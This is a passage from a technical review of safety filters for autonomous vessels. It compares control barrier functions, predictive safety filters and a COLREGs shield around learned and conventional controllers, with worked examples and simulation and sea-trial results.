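In the example, the starboard centre is 250 metres to the right of the vessel. The squared distance from there to the obstacle is 300² + 250² = 152,500, and the square of the sum of the two radii is 450² = 202,500. The barrier is therefore −50,000, where the distance formula gave +50,000. The barrier would have reached zero at 374 metres, the distance at which the vessel had to start turning.

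This choice of h also brings the turn rate into the calculation. On a straight course, the circle's centre moves forward with the ship. As the ship turns to starboard, the centre slows, and in the tightest possible turn it stands still while the ship circles round it. If the obstacle is stationary, that turn keeps h constant, so the filter always has at least one permitted command. This argument fails if the obstacle is a moving ship, which may approach the circle while the centre stands still. Lee and colleagues include the other ship's velocity in dh/dt, but they do not prove that a permitted command always exists.

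The COLREGs are applied before the optimisation. A separate module checks whether DCPA and TCPA are both below set thresholds, or whether the ships are already too close. If so, it classifies the encounter as head-on, crossing or overtaking from the ships' relative heading and bearing. The scheme gives both ships matching roles, so they cannot both classify the other as overtaking. The filter then applies the port barrier if the ship should pass on that side and the starboard barrier in all other cases. Rule 17 at first requires a stand-on vessel to hold its course and speed, but the quadratic program has no term that enforces this. Whether a turn is early and substantial depends on tuning. Designers can produce earlier and gentler turns by enlarging the circle beyond the ship's true turning radius.

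Lee and colleagues compared this filter with model predictive control (MPC), which plans a trajectory for a period ahead, carries out the first command and plans again. In one test, a ship had to avoid six others that kept their course and speed. In another, four ships started on a circle and headed for its centre.

| Test | Method | Average computing time | Longest computing time | Average distance off route | Control effort |
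|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six ships to avoid | MPC | 23.35 ms | 40.18 ms | 391 m | 8.66 |
| Six ships to avoid | Turning-circle filter | 0.14 ms | 1.80 ms | 440 m | 6.16 |
| Four ships meeting | MPC | 12.60 ms | 38.70 ms | 53 m | 15.29 |
| Four ships meeting | Turning-circle filter | 0.09 ms | 1.62 ms | 61 m | 12.25 |

The filter was roughly 150 times faster than MPC on average. The speed matters less on a ship than on a drone, since even the slowest MPC calculation took 40 milliseconds and ships need new commands only every second or so. Lee and colleagues describe the two methods' collision avoidance as comparable, and the plotted tracks look similar, but the evidence on safety is weaker than the evidence on speed because the comparison gives no collision counts or closest distances.

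The filtered controller was a conventional waypoint follower with no learned component. The simulated ships could also change their turn rate instantly, so the tests did not include the steering lag of a large vessel.

### Moving obstacles and a boat at sea

Trende and Ögren can prove more because they simplify the obstacle. They draw a straight line that touches it and treat everything beyond the line as forbidden. Their h is the distance to that line minus the boat's own radius and the room it needs to turn away. With a turning radius r and a stationary line, the room needed is

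r(1 − cos β)

where β is the angle through which the boat must turn to run parallel to the line. A boat heading straight at the line has β = 90 degrees and needs one full turning radius, 250 metres in the example.

If the line moves towards the boat, the boat has to turn past parallel until it is moving away as fast as the line advances, and the line gets closer while the boat turns. If the line in the example advances at 1 metre per second, the boat needs about 334 metres of room instead of 250. The formula applies only if the line advances no faster than the boat can travel.

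For one such line moving at constant velocity, Trende and Ögren prove that their safe set contains exactly the situations from which some controller could keep the boat clear, and that a permitted turn always exists within it. Because a straight line exaggerates the size of a round obstacle, the filter tries twelve orientations of the line at each step and uses the one that changes the desired command least.

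The researchers ran 500 simulations of each of four barriers, with an obstacle moving at random speeds and angles across the path of a slow vessel. The direct trip took 75 seconds. Their filter added 6.8 seconds on average, compared with 10.3 for a barrier whose line always faced the boat and more than 33 for each of two higher-order distance barriers. One of the higher-order barriers, which other researchers had recently proposed for boats, also allowed a few collisions with obstacles slower than the vessel. The other three barriers allowed none at those speeds.

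The researchers then tested the filter at sea on a hydrofoil boat with a speed of 5 metres per second and a turning radius of 10 metres. The boat avoided a stationary obstacle in one run and an obstacle moving at 1 metre per second in another. It stayed further from the obstacles than the simulation had predicted, probably because its steering did not respond in exact proportion to the commands. Trende and Ögren defend the small margins by arguing that it is easier to add a known allowance for model error to a precise barrier than to one that is overcautious by an unpredictable amount.

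A conventional heading controller steered the simulated vessels, and no part of the filtered system was learned. The barrier does not account for the COLREGs, which the researchers leave to future work.

### A tanker in heavy traffic

A merchant ship needs far more room to turn than a hydrofoil with a 10-metre turning radius. Lee's simulated tanker has a turning radius of 640 metres, and it passed up to 16 moving ships and five stationary obstacles on a 33.7-kilometre route. Lee used the barriers as constraints inside a non-learned MPC planner, which planned ten minutes ahead and could therefore allow for the steering lag.

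The study compared a distance barrier, a turning-circle barrier with the side fixed by each ship's bearing, and a version that planned for all 16 combinations of sides around the four nearest ships and used the one with the lowest objective value. A run succeeded if the tanker finished in time without entering any ship's safety zone.

| Moving ships | Distance barrier | One turning circle per ship | All 16 combinations |
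|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40% | 76% | 99% |
| 12 | 31% | 77% | 97% |
| 16 | 20% | 65% | 86% |

Each figure comes from 100 runs. The planner did poorly with the distance barrier, even when it planned ten minutes ahead. Turning circles helped a great deal, but fixing the side in advance left the tanker with no alternative when another vessel was on that side. Its median intrusion into a safety zone was then 605 metres, compared with 250 metres for the distance barrier. When the version that compared all the combinations failed, its median intrusion was 44 metres.

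A COLREGs rule module that picks the starboard side for every ship also fixes the passing sides in advance. Lee suggests adding a penalty for passing on the wrong side, which would make the rule a preference and let the planner use that side when the preferred one is blocked. The constraints in the main tests were also soft. The planner could break them at a high penalty when it found no better solution, so the invariance proof does not apply. The other ships in the tests never changed course or speed.

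### Assuming the worst of other vessels

All these barriers need a forecast of what the other vessel will do, usually that it will carry on as before. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (Paine, Long and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that every other vessel will make the most dangerous move it can. Each uncrewed surface vehicle (USV) runs its own filter without knowing the others' intentions or commands.

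In the worked example, h could fall by up to 1,000 m² per second. Under this assumption, a boat capable of 1 metre per second could reduce h by 2 × 300 × 1 = 600 m² per second by heading straight for the vessel. That leaves 400 m² per second for the vessel's motion, so its permitted closing speed drops from 1.67 to 0.67 metres per second. If the boat is capable of 5 metres per second, the vessel has to retreat at 3.33 metres per second, even if the boat is stationary.

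Paine and colleagues use the plain distance formula but measure from a point 2 metres ahead of the vessel's pivot. A turn immediately moves this point sideways, so dh/dt depends on the rudder. The method assumes the vessel can change its turn rate instantly, which is reasonable for small craft with responsive thrusters but would be inaccurate for a tanker.

Simulations tested the filter by sending vessels across a 64-metre circle at 1 to 2 metres per second, so that they met in the middle. The filter, a conventional controller that follows the COLREGs, and the two combined each went through 100,000 encounters. An approach within 10 metres counted as a near miss, and one within 3 metres as a collision.

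| Method | Near misses | Collisions | Extra time per crossing | Extra distance per crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLREGs controller alone | 929 | 34 | 22% | 3.6% |
| Barrier filter alone | 174 | 0 | 24% | 25% |
| Both | 13 | 0 | 21% | 5.4% |

The COLREGs controller was efficient but sometimes let vessels get too close, partly because the rules cover pairs of ships and these vessels could meet three others at once. The filter prevented the collisions but sent vessels on long detours when used alone. The two worked best together, because the COLREGs controller often slowed a vessel down to let the others pass, and the filter rarely had to act.

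The filter was supposed to keep the vessels 15 metres apart, so each near miss, an approach within 10 metres, breached its limit. The simulation included small disturbances that pushed the vessels around, and when no command satisfied every constraint, the filter loosened the ones that conflicted. The absence of collisions is therefore a measured result, not a consequence of the theorem. If the encounters were independent, that result would still be compatible with a true collision rate of up to about three in 100,000.

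Paine and colleagues also ran the crossing test on the water with three different uncrewed vessels, the largest about 5 metres long, and one small boat with a human driver. The driver deliberately ignored the COLREGs at times and steered as straight as possible for the other side. The four vessels completed several rounds in about an hour without a collision, some with the filter alone and some with both the filter and the COLREGs controller. In one round with the filter alone, the largest vessel made several sharp turns before turning completely around. In both the simulations and these trials, the filter corrected commands from conventional controllers.

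### Barrier filters around learned controllers

Researchers have mostly tested maritime barrier filters with conventional controllers, and results with learned ones are limited. In *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution*, Gonzalez, Paine and colleagues (2026) tested learned controllers on the water with a worst-case filter. Small neural networks steered teams of boats in a mock rescue of swimmers. The networks were trained with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and mutates the best performers, rather than with reinforcement learning. Software on each boat combined the network's preferred course and speed with those of a COLREGs controller and a controller that kept the boat inside the test area. The filter then checked the result.

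The filter was set to keep vessels at least 13 metres apart. In seven runs, three with eight boats and four with four, the learned teams had 18 approaches within 8 metres and three within 4 metres, but no collisions. In two of the four-boat runs, a human driver tried to obstruct them, which the networks had not encountered in training. Teams with a simple hand-written rescue rule had similar numbers of close approaches, so the filter worked about equally well with either controller, as the theory predicts. However, neither kind of team kept to the 13-metre limit. The trials took place on a river, and the filter's model did not include currents.

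For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, the most informative test is a simulation by Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty*. They trained a policy with PPO to steer a 2-metre underactuated craft. Their barrier gives credit for the vessel's ability to brake and turn. For a vessel still outside the safety radius and closing on another, it has the form

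h = A(sideways speed)² − (closing speed)² + 2a(clearance)q² + (clearance/T)²

The clearance is the remaining distance to the safety radius. A grows with distance and shrinks when the other vessel's position is uncertain, a is the available deceleration, and T is the time the vessel needs for a quarter turn. The factor q is one when the vessel points along the line to the other vessel and zero when it points perpendicular to that line, in which case braking does not reduce the closing speed.

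At 300 metres, the vessel in the worked example can decelerate at 0.05 metres per second squared and takes 80 seconds to make a quarter turn. The barrier is 0 − 25 + 10 + 1.6, or about −13, which is correctly negative for a vessel that can neither stop nor turn in time.

Zhang and colleagues trained the policy without the filter, among three to six other vessels, and tested it among three to ten. The other vessels moved in straight lines and did not react. A run succeeded if the craft reached its goal without a collision or a timeout. The policy alone succeeded in 83.6% of 1,600 scenarios. The success rate was 88.0% with an older barrier filter that did not account for braking and turning in this way, and 93.6% with the new filter. With ten other vessels, four more than the maximum in training, the success rate was 82.0% with the new filter and 68.5% with the older one.

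In one of the ten-vessel scenarios, another vessel approached from behind on the port side. The older filter reduced the policy's turn towards it, but after 2.7 seconds could find no permitted command, and the vessels collided 1.2 seconds later. The new filter began correcting the policy's commands within the first tenth of a second, and the vessels passed safely.

A 6% failure rate is much higher than the word "guarantee" suggests. Zhang and colleagues prove their theorem only for a single other vessel. They assume that a permitted command always exists and that h is still non-negative each time the filter updates its estimate of the other vessel's position. With several vessels, the filter could loosen its constraints, as in the study by Paine and colleagues.

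The filter did much less to improve compliance with the traffic rules (COLREGs), which rose only from 49.0% to 52.3% in head-on encounters and in crossings where the craft must give way. In these encounters, the filter shifts the steering command to starboard and then finds the nearest safe command. The reward used in training had no term for the COLREGs, and the filter's slight shift to starboard could not make up for a policy that had never learned to give way.

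## How does a predictive safety filter check a manoeuvre in advance?

A predictive safety filter (PSF) accepts a command only after finding a plan that begins with it. The plan must keep the vessel clear of every obstacle for a set time ahead and end in a situation where the vessel can stay safe. If the policy's command has no such plan, the filter uses the nearest command that has one. The filter uses a model of the vessel to calculate at every step how much room the vessel needs, whereas with a barrier function the designer has to work this out beforehand. In simulations of a small model ship, such a filter prevented nearly all of a learned policy's collisions. It stepped in at the last moment and did not apply the COLREGs.

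### One plan per step

Wabersich and Zeilinger set out the method for learned controllers of all kinds in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018). At each step, the filter solves an optimisation problem over the next N commands, u₀ to u_(N−1), and the situations x₀ to x_N that they lead to:

minimise |u₀ − u_policy|²

subject to

- x₀ is the present situation
- x_(i+1) = f(x_i, u_i), where f is the model of the vessel's motion
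- every u_i is within the limits of the rudder and engine
- every x_i is a safe distance from where the obstacles should be at that moment
- x_N is in the terminal safe set

Only the first command, u₀, appears in the quantity to be minimised. The solver can choose the other commands freely, since they serve only to show that a way out exists. The vessel carries out u₀, and the filter then solves the problem again with the policy's next proposal.

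Suppose the policy proposes to hold course. If the plan "hold course for one step, then turn hard to starboard" meets all the constraints, the filter passes the policy's command unchanged. The ship may never make the hard turn, because the filter looks for a new plan at each step. Ordinary MPC solves a similar problem but minimises the distance from a desired track, so it navigates the ship itself.

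### Why the plan must end somewhere safe

The vessel in the barrier examples, moving at 5 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, had to start turning at least 374 metres away to stay 200 metres from the obstacle's centre. Suppose a filter predicts 20 seconds ahead and has no terminal set. The vessel covers 100 metres in that time, so at 374 metres the plan "hold course" ends at 274 metres and passes the check. The filter would not reject the plan until the vessel was 300 metres away, which is too late to turn and still keep the 200-metre distance.

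A horizon of about 50 seconds would include the closest approach to this obstacle, but another obstacle could lie just beyond the end of the plan. The terminal set removes this problem. It could contain, for example, every situation in which the vessel can circle at full rudder without coming within 200 metres of an obstacle. The plan "hold course for one more step, then circle" then fails as soon as that step would take the vessel within 374 metres of the obstacle, so the filter acts in time however short its horizon.

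*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) points out that the terminal set can be small and simple, because planning extends safety to all the situations from which the vessel can reach it. But the vessel must be able to reach it within the horizon. If only a stopped vessel counted as safe, the vessel in the example would need 100 seconds to stop from full speed, slowing at 0.05 metres per second squared. A filter with a 60-second horizon would therefore find no valid plan at full speed, even on an empty sea. A short horizon makes a filter with a terminal set too cautious, whereas it makes a filter without one act too late.

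The terminal set also completes the proof, by the same induction as for Black-Box Simplex. After the vessel carries out the first command of a valid plan, the remaining commands still lead to the terminal set, and the set's controller can add one more command that keeps the vessel inside. The filter therefore always has a valid plan for the next step, a property called recursive feasibility. This guarantee requires a valid plan at the start, an accurate model and obstacles that move as forecast. For uncertain models, Wabersich and Zeilinger surround the predicted track with a tube that widens over time and keep the whole tube within the limits. The guarantee then holds with a chosen probability.

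As Krasowski and colleagues warned, moving obstacles can make a terminal set unsafe, for instance when another ship sails into the turning circle. A stopped ship also drifts with the current.

### When the solver finds no plan

Because realistic ship dynamics make the problem nonconvex, a solver may settle on a poor plan or find none when a better one exists. For example, plans that pass an obstacle to port and plans that pass it to starboard form separate families, and a solver that starts in one may never reach the other. The solver may also run out of time. A full-length plan can actually cease to exist if the vessel may safely leave the terminal set again, which Wabersich and Zeilinger allow.

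If the filter cannot find a plan of N steps, the algorithm looks for one of N − 1 steps, then N − 2, and so on. The unused part of the previous plan is always a valid choice. If the steps run out, the vessel has reached the terminal set and that set's controller takes over. With 50 steps of half a second, the filter has 25 seconds to find a new full-length plan before this happens. The Black-Box Simplex design also stores its last accepted plan as a fallback. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* also describes a simpler variant, model predictive shielding, which simulates one fixed backup policy instead of searching for a plan. This avoids the optimisation, but it rejects any command after which the only safe manoeuvre is one the backup policy would not make.

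A stored plan is useful only if the vessel is close to its predicted position. If a gust pushes the vessel to 198 metres from the obstacle, every possible plan starts with a violation. The problem then has no solution, and the filter cannot supply a command when the vessel most needs one. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, call this the major drawback of such methods.

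The usual remedy is a slack variable. The constraint becomes "at least 200 metres minus s", where s cannot be negative, and the objective includes a large penalty on s. The problem then has a solution, with s starting at 2 metres, but the safety distance is now a strong preference rather than a requirement. If the penalty is too small, the solver may return a plan that passes slightly closer to stay nearer to the policy's command, even when a fully safe plan exists.

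The filter can avoid this trade-off by splitting the calculation into two steps. It first finds the smallest slack that the situation allows, then keeps that slack fixed and finds the command nearest to the policy's. Whenever the original problem has a solution, this method gives the same one. However, it does not ensure that the vessel gets back to 200 metres. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore make the constraints progressively stricter along the plan and apply a barrier function to the plan's final state. They prove that the total slack then keeps shrinking, which brings the vessel back towards the safe set, and they demonstrate this in two numerical examples. *A multiobjective approach to robust predictive control barrier functions for discrete-time systems* (2025) develops a robust version. This kind of recovery helps if the vessel has entered a 200-metre margin but has not collided.

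### A model supply ship in simulation

*Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation* (Vaaler, Husa and colleagues, 2023; published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2024) is the most detailed ship study. It simulates Cybership II, a 24-kilogram, 1:70 scale model of a supply ship. The filter plans 25 seconds ahead, in 50 half-second steps. In that time the model travels about 15 metres at its top speed, which is roughly 0.6 metres per second when calculated from its published thrust and resistance. Under the usual scaling rule, in which time grows with the square root of length, 25 seconds for the model corresponds to about three and a half minutes for the full-size ship.

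Vaaler and colleagues trained the policy with PPO to follow a path and avoid obstacles. The policy receives the ship's position relative to the path and the readings of a simulated lidar, a laser rangefinder with 180 beams that reach 150 metres. A separate network, trained beforehand, converts the readings into an estimate of collision risk. The policy outputs a forward force and a turning moment. Training rewards fast progress close to the path and penalises being near obstacles, collisions and each correction by the filter.

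For stationary obstacles, the filter takes up to five of the nearest lidar points in each of 20 sectors and stays at least 13 metres from each point. For other ships, it receives the exact position, length and velocity, and assumes that each will keep its course and speed throughout the horizon. It must stay at least one ship's length plus 5 metres from each ship's centre.

The terminal set limits the vessel's speeds at the end of the plan so that a simple controller can keep it within a fixed distance of the end point. The end point must be further from every obstacle by that distance. Vaaler and colleagues' proof that the controller can do this covers only a simplified, linear model of the ship, and they note that it needs checking against the full model. The set accounts for obstacles only where they are at the end of the plan, so another ship that is still moving could arrive later. The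 constraints on speed and obstacles also have slack, so a plan can violate them. The results therefore measure how well the filter works, but the proof does not guarantee them.

The simplest random training scenarios had eight stationary obstacles scattered around a 500-metre path. A harder version had five stationary and five moving obstacles, and the hardest added currents of up to about 20% of the vessel's top speed and disturbing forces of up to about 20% of its maximum thrust. A routine called an observer estimated these forces from the vessel's motion and passed the estimates to the filter and the policy. Each policy trained for a million steps. For the final tests, the policies trained for two million steps in the hardest scenarios. Those tests used terrain and recorded traffic from the Trondheim Fjord.

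| Test, 100 runs each | Collisions, policy trained and run without the filter | Collisions, policy trained and run with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacles | 2 | 0 |
| Stationary and moving obstacles | 4 | 0 |
| The same, with currents and disturbing forces | 5 | 0 |
| Recorded crossing traffic off Trondheim | 17 | 0 |

The difference in the first row could be chance, but 28 collisions against none over 400 runs is too large a gap for that. However, some of the improvement comes from the filter having the other ships' velocities, which the policy lacked. When Vaaler and colleagues gave the filter only lidar data, it did not prevent all collisions with moving obstacles during training.

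In two harder areas of the fjord, the vessel had three collisions in 200 runs with the filter, far fewer than without it. One occurred at Agdenes, a narrow entrance with two-way traffic. Another ship was due to cross ahead at a safe distance, but it turned to starboard, towards the vessel, when the two were close. The filter had predicted that the ship would hold a straight track, and the vessel had too little thrust to get clear. The other ships followed recorded tracks and could not react to the vessel, so collisions might have been less likely in real traffic.

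The other two collisions happened among the islets of Sørbuøya, where the vessel also got stuck in some runs. The safety distance closed off gaps that the vessel could have passed through, and the policy had rarely needed to turn back during training.

The filter made path-following slightly worse in the simplest scenarios, because it kept the vessel further from obstacles near the path. Off Trondheim, the average deviation from the path was much larger. One run contributed heavily to that average, apparently because the vessel tried to pass ahead of a crossing ship, failed, and ran alongside it until it was several hundred metres off its path.

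An officer who had to give way in that crossing would normally have passed astern, as Rule 15 implies. Vaaler and colleagues did not include the COLREGs in the reward or the filter's constraints, and nothing in the optimisation favours a turn to starboard. The filter also acted too late to satisfy Rule 16. Because it changes a command as little as possible, it did not intervene until the last step before a collision became unavoidable, when the vessel was already very close to the obstacles. A larger safety distance would make it act earlier, but would also close more gaps like those at Sørbuøya.

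### The Trondheim ferry and tests on the water

*Modular Collision Avoidance Using Predictive Safety Filters* (Vaaler, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) describes a related filter that also guards against grounding. The team designed it for a small prototype ferry and tested it in simulations with map data from Trondheim. Map data is valuable because a lidar above the waterline cannot detect a shoal. The filter accepts a sequence of commands from any controller and changes it as little as possible. It avoided stationary and moving obstacles in several realistic scenarios. According to Robinson's conference abstract for the project, the tests with stationary obstacles covered many starting conditions. The study shows that the approach works for a second type of vessel, but a few traffic scenarios are not enough to estimate how often it would fail.

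In real traffic, a filter would have to rely on estimates of other ships' velocities. *Digital Twin of Autonomous Surface Vessels for Safe Maritime Navigation* (Menges, Von Brandis and Rasheed, 2024) estimates them by combining simulated lidar with the position reports that ships broadcast by radio. It then applies a predictive filter to a learned controller in a virtual copy of the Trondheim Fjord built with a game engine. An earlier version without the filter had encountered potential collisions when obstacles moved quickly.

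These three projects all tested their filters in simulation. *Safe Motion Planning and Control Using Predictive and Adaptive Barrier Methods* (2025) tested a related method ten times in a swimming pool. A small autonomous boat called Roboat had to follow a straight line down a lane in which four loose plastic boxes floated at random positions. The boat used MPC and barrier functions to plan its own way round the boxes, so the experiment did not test whether a filter can correct a learned policy. Barrier filters have been tested more on the water, including in trials by Paine and colleagues.

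### Should the policy train with the filter on?

A filter that prevents crashes during training lets each simulated voyage last longer. In the study of Cybership II, the policy without a filter crashed in about 40% of its voyages over the first 200,000 training steps, and each crash ended the voyage. The filtered policy met several dangerous situations in one voyage and continued after each. It needed fewer voyages to perform satisfactorily, and in one sample scenario it found a near-optimal route sooner. By the end of training, the two policies usually chose similar paths in the random scenarios, so the filter helped mainly in the early stages.

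The risk is that the policy learns to rely on its protection, as in the pendulum tests by Phan and colleagues. Vaaler and colleagues measured this by training policies with the filter on and testing them with it off, among stationary obstacles.

| Penalties during training | Runs without a collision when the filter was off |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| For corrections by the filter | 94% |
| For being near obstacles | 99% |
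| Both | 99% |

A penalty for corrections mostly solved the problem. The penalty for being near obstacles worked even better, probably because it applies well before the filter has to act.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, studied the same question with a small quadrotor drone that had to fly a figure of eight. The safety limits cut off the edges of the figure, so no policy could follow it perfectly and stay safe. They trained policies with PPO and varied the penalty for corrections. The maximum score was 250.

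| Training | Average score with the filter on | Average score with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

The policy with the best score under the filter could barely fly the figure without it. Raising the penalty weight to 10 lowered the score by about three points, but the resulting policy scored equally well with or without the filter. That seems worthwhile for a ship, whose filter might fail or find no solution. However, the score measures only how closely the drone followed the figure. Every policy broke the safety limits at times with the filter off, so a penalty during training does not replace the filter.

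Policies trained with the filter reached a score of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps, but each step took five times as long to compute, so training would have taken about twice as long on the same computer. In a more detailed simulation of the drone, the filter accounted for a smaller share of the computation, and unfiltered steps were only 13% faster. Vaaler and colleagues also found that the filter added little to the computing time for their ship.

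Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then flew a real drone with the filter on. A policy trained with the filter scored up to 20% higher than one trained without any safety penalty, but at most 1.5% higher than one trained with a penalty for breaking the limits instead of the filter. A penalty alone therefore gave most of the benefit in flight, although the filter also greatly reduced violations during training.

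*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a filter need not limit how good the final policy can become, so long as the filter stays on when the policy is in use. A filter that blocks safe routes would still reduce the policy's performance, as the islets of Sørbuøya illustrate. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) recommends using the same filter in training and in operation, so that the policy learns tactics that rarely trigger it.

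### Planning ahead or limiting the rate

A barrier filter accounts for the ship's future motion only as far as the designer has built it into the formula for h, while a predictive filter simulates that motion. The simulation can allow for a tanker's slow steering without a special formula if the model is accurate and the horizon is long enough. The predictive filter does not act sooner as a result. It normally waits to intervene, because it has no equivalent of the barrier's rate constant and only has to keep one escape open.

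Planning takes extra computing time. In the Roboat study, MPC with barrier constraints took a median of 18 milliseconds per step and a maximum of 39, while a quadratic program with a higher-order barrier took a median of 0.05 milliseconds and a maximum of 0.18. The filter for Cybership II averaged under 10 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a ship. The longest time matters more than the average, and another Roboat planner had a median of 8 milliseconds but once took 67.

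A predictive filter that finds no new valid plan can continue with its last one while it keeps searching, whereas a barrier filter that finds no permitted command has no stored plan to follow. The predictive filter's stored plan still depends on the same traffic forecast, so it would not have helped at Agdenes, where the other ship's turn had made the forecast wrong.

The methods can be combined. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that the smallest total slack in their recovery method, calculated for each situation, is a barrier function. They suggest training a neural network to approximate this function, which would avoid solving the slack problem on board. The approximation would need its own proof, because an error could make an unsafe situation look safe.

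## Can the collision regulations be enforced by a shield?

A shield can enforce the COLREGs only after someone has turned them into exact conditions that a computer can check. Researchers have done this for two power-driven ships meeting on the open sea. In simulation, their shield kept a learned policy from ever violating the formal rules. But they had to choose many of the numbers in the conditions themselves, and the conditions do not cover fog, good seamanship or three ships with conflicting duties.

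### Why positions are not enough

Two ships' current positions are enough to tell whether they are too close, but which ship must give way can also depend on how the encounter began. Suppose another ship is 100 degrees to starboard of your ship's heading, slightly faster and on a converging course. If it came up from further astern, it is overtaking, and Rule 13 requires it to keep clear. If it has been in that direction from the start, it is crossing, and your ship must give way. The positions, headings and speeds are the same in both cases, so a formula that uses only those quantities cannot determine which ship must give way.

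A ship that has not yet turned may be about to give way or may be breaking the rule, and only the next minute or two will show which.

Temporal logic is a notation for conditions of this kind. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic, including G ("at every moment from now on"), F ("at some moment") and U ("until"). Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, use it to write the rule for a ship that must give way in a crossing. In words, with their numbers, the rule is:

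Whenever a crossing encounter lasts at least a minute, the ship must turn at least 20 degrees to starboard within 130 seconds of the encounter's start and be off the collision course at some point between 60 and 200 seconds after the encounter's start.

In symbols, with ⇒ for "implies", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", this becomes:

G( persistent_crossing ⇒ F[0, 130 s] turned_to_starboard ∧ F[60 s, 200 s] ¬collision_possible )

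Rules 15 and 16 contain none of these numbers. A formula like this can also give a score, called its robustness, that is positive if the ship met the rule and negative if it did not. The score grows with the margin. The search that Müller and colleagues used to provoke violations worked by lowering such scores.

### Sorting encounters into roles

Krasowski and Althoff formalised three give-way rules, the stand-on rule and an emergency rule. They also wrote a safe-speed rule, but only as a speed limit that their simulated ship could not exceed.

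The shield first tests whether a collision is possible. It treats a collision as possible if the ships' present courses and speeds would bring them within about three ship lengths of each other and the distance between them divided by their relative speed is no more than seven minutes. The shield then assigns a role based on the geometry of the encounter.

| Role of one's own ship | Position of the other ship | Further conditions | Duty |
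|---|---|---|---|
| Give way, head-on | Within 5° of the bow | Its heading is within 5° of the opposite heading | Turn at least 20° to starboard |
| Give way, crossing | 5° to 112.5° to starboard | It is heading towards the left | Turn at least 20° to starboard |
| Give way, overtaking | Ahead, with one's own ship in its stern sector | One's own ship is faster, and the headings differ by less than 67.5° | Turn at least 20° to either side |
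| Stand on | 5° to 112.5° to port, or overtaking from astern | If to port, it is heading towards the right | Hold course and speed |

Once a give-way role applies, it stays in force until a collision is no longer possible, so the shield still treats an overtaking ship as overtaking after the angles have changed. Under Rule 13, the overtaking ship's duty lasts longer, until it is finally past.

Krasowski and Althoff prove that no two of these roles can apply at once, but not that one of them always applies, and the published thresholds leave a gap. Suppose two ships of equal speed are on a collision course, with headings 8 degrees from exactly opposite. Each ship is then 4 degrees off the other's bow. The headings differ too much for a head-on encounter, and the bearing is too small for a crossing. No give-way or stand-on rule applies, so the shield does not restrict the policy's actions until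 the emergency rule takes effect. An officer would treat this as a head-on meeting under Rule 14, which covers ships that meet "nearly" head-on.

### How the shield restricts the policy

The shield tracks the encounter with a statechart, a diagram of modes and the conditions for moving between them. The statechart has six modes: one for no encounter, one for each of the four roles, and one for emergencies. The emergency rule has the highest priority and the stand-on rule the lowest. At each step, the shield masks every action that the current mode does not allow.

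When no collision is possible, the policy may combine any of seven accelerations with any of seven turning rates. When the ship is the stand-on vessel, the policy can only hold course and speed. In an emergency, it can only hand the ship to a conventional controller.

The policy has a real choice during an encounter only when it must give way. The shield then finds the permitted turns by a search:

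1. It takes each turning rate that changes the heading by at least 20 degrees in 40 seconds. There are two on each side, which turn the ship by about 28 and 41 degrees. For head-on and crossing encounters, it considers only turns to starboard.
2. It simulates the turn, assuming that the other ship holds its course and speed. The manoeuvre passes if the ships' outlines never overlap, with the other ship's outline enlarged by a safety margin, and if a collision is no longer possible at the end.
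3. If no manoeuvre passes, the shield extends it by another 40 seconds. The ship may either continue to turn or straighten out and hold or increase its speed. The search stops when it finds a manoeuvre that passes, or after 200 seconds.
4. The policy chooses among the turns that begin a verified manoeuvre. It must then follow one of the verified continuations until the encounter is over.

The search is fast because it considers few manoeuvres. For example, a ship cannot switch back and forth between accelerations, so the number of branches does not multiply at every step.

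The restrictions change abruptly when the mode changes, which is why Zhang and colleagues criticise discrete rule logic and prefer a continuous push to starboard. The barrier results showed that the policy still broke the rules in nearly half of the relevant encounters with this gentler method.

### The emergency controller

An emergency begins when the other ship could hit one's own ship within three minutes if one's own ship held its course and speed. The shield calculates every position that the other ship could reach, whether or not it follows the rules, with a top speed of 10 metres per second and an acceleration of up to 0.045 metres per second squared in any direction. After three minutes, these positions extend up to about 730 metres from where the other ship would have been on a steady course.

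The controller has three manoeuvres. It normally steers for a point behind the other ship's stern. If the other ship is approaching from ahead, steering for its stern would bring the two ships bow to bow, so the controller first turns 90 degrees away. If the other ship is coming up from almost directly astern and a burst of speed would avoid a collision, the controller accelerates for a minute, gaining about 3 metres per second. The emergency ends when the other ship is behind, moving away and at least two ship lengths distant.

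### Results in simulation

Krasowski and Althoff simulated a 175-metre container ship with a top speed of 9.5 metres per second. They built 2,000 encounters with one other ship, starting 2 to 3.5 kilometres from the closest approach, and kept 30% of them for testing. The other ship held a nearly constant course and speed and never reacted. They trained three kinds of policy with PPO, each with ten random seeds and three million steps. The first was rewarded for reaching the goal and avoiding collisions, the second was also rewarded for following the COLREGs, and the third had the same rewards as the second plus the shield.

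The policies were also tested on 49 encounters taken from position reports that ships broadcast off the US coast in January 2019. In each encounter, the simulated ship replaced one of the recorded ships.

| Reward | Shield in training | Shield in test | Collisions, built encounters | Violations per voyage, built encounters | Goal reached, built encounters | Goal reached, recorded encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
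| Plain | No | No | 3.13% | 2.65 | 86.8% | 83.1% |
| With COLREGs | No | No | 2.85% | 2.24 | 90.7% | 84.7% |
| Plain | No | Yes | 0% | 0 | 44.0% | 78.3% |
| With COLREGs | No | Yes | 0% | 0 | 47.6% | 82.4% |
| With COLREGs | Yes | Yes | 0% | 0 | 86.3% | 78.2% |

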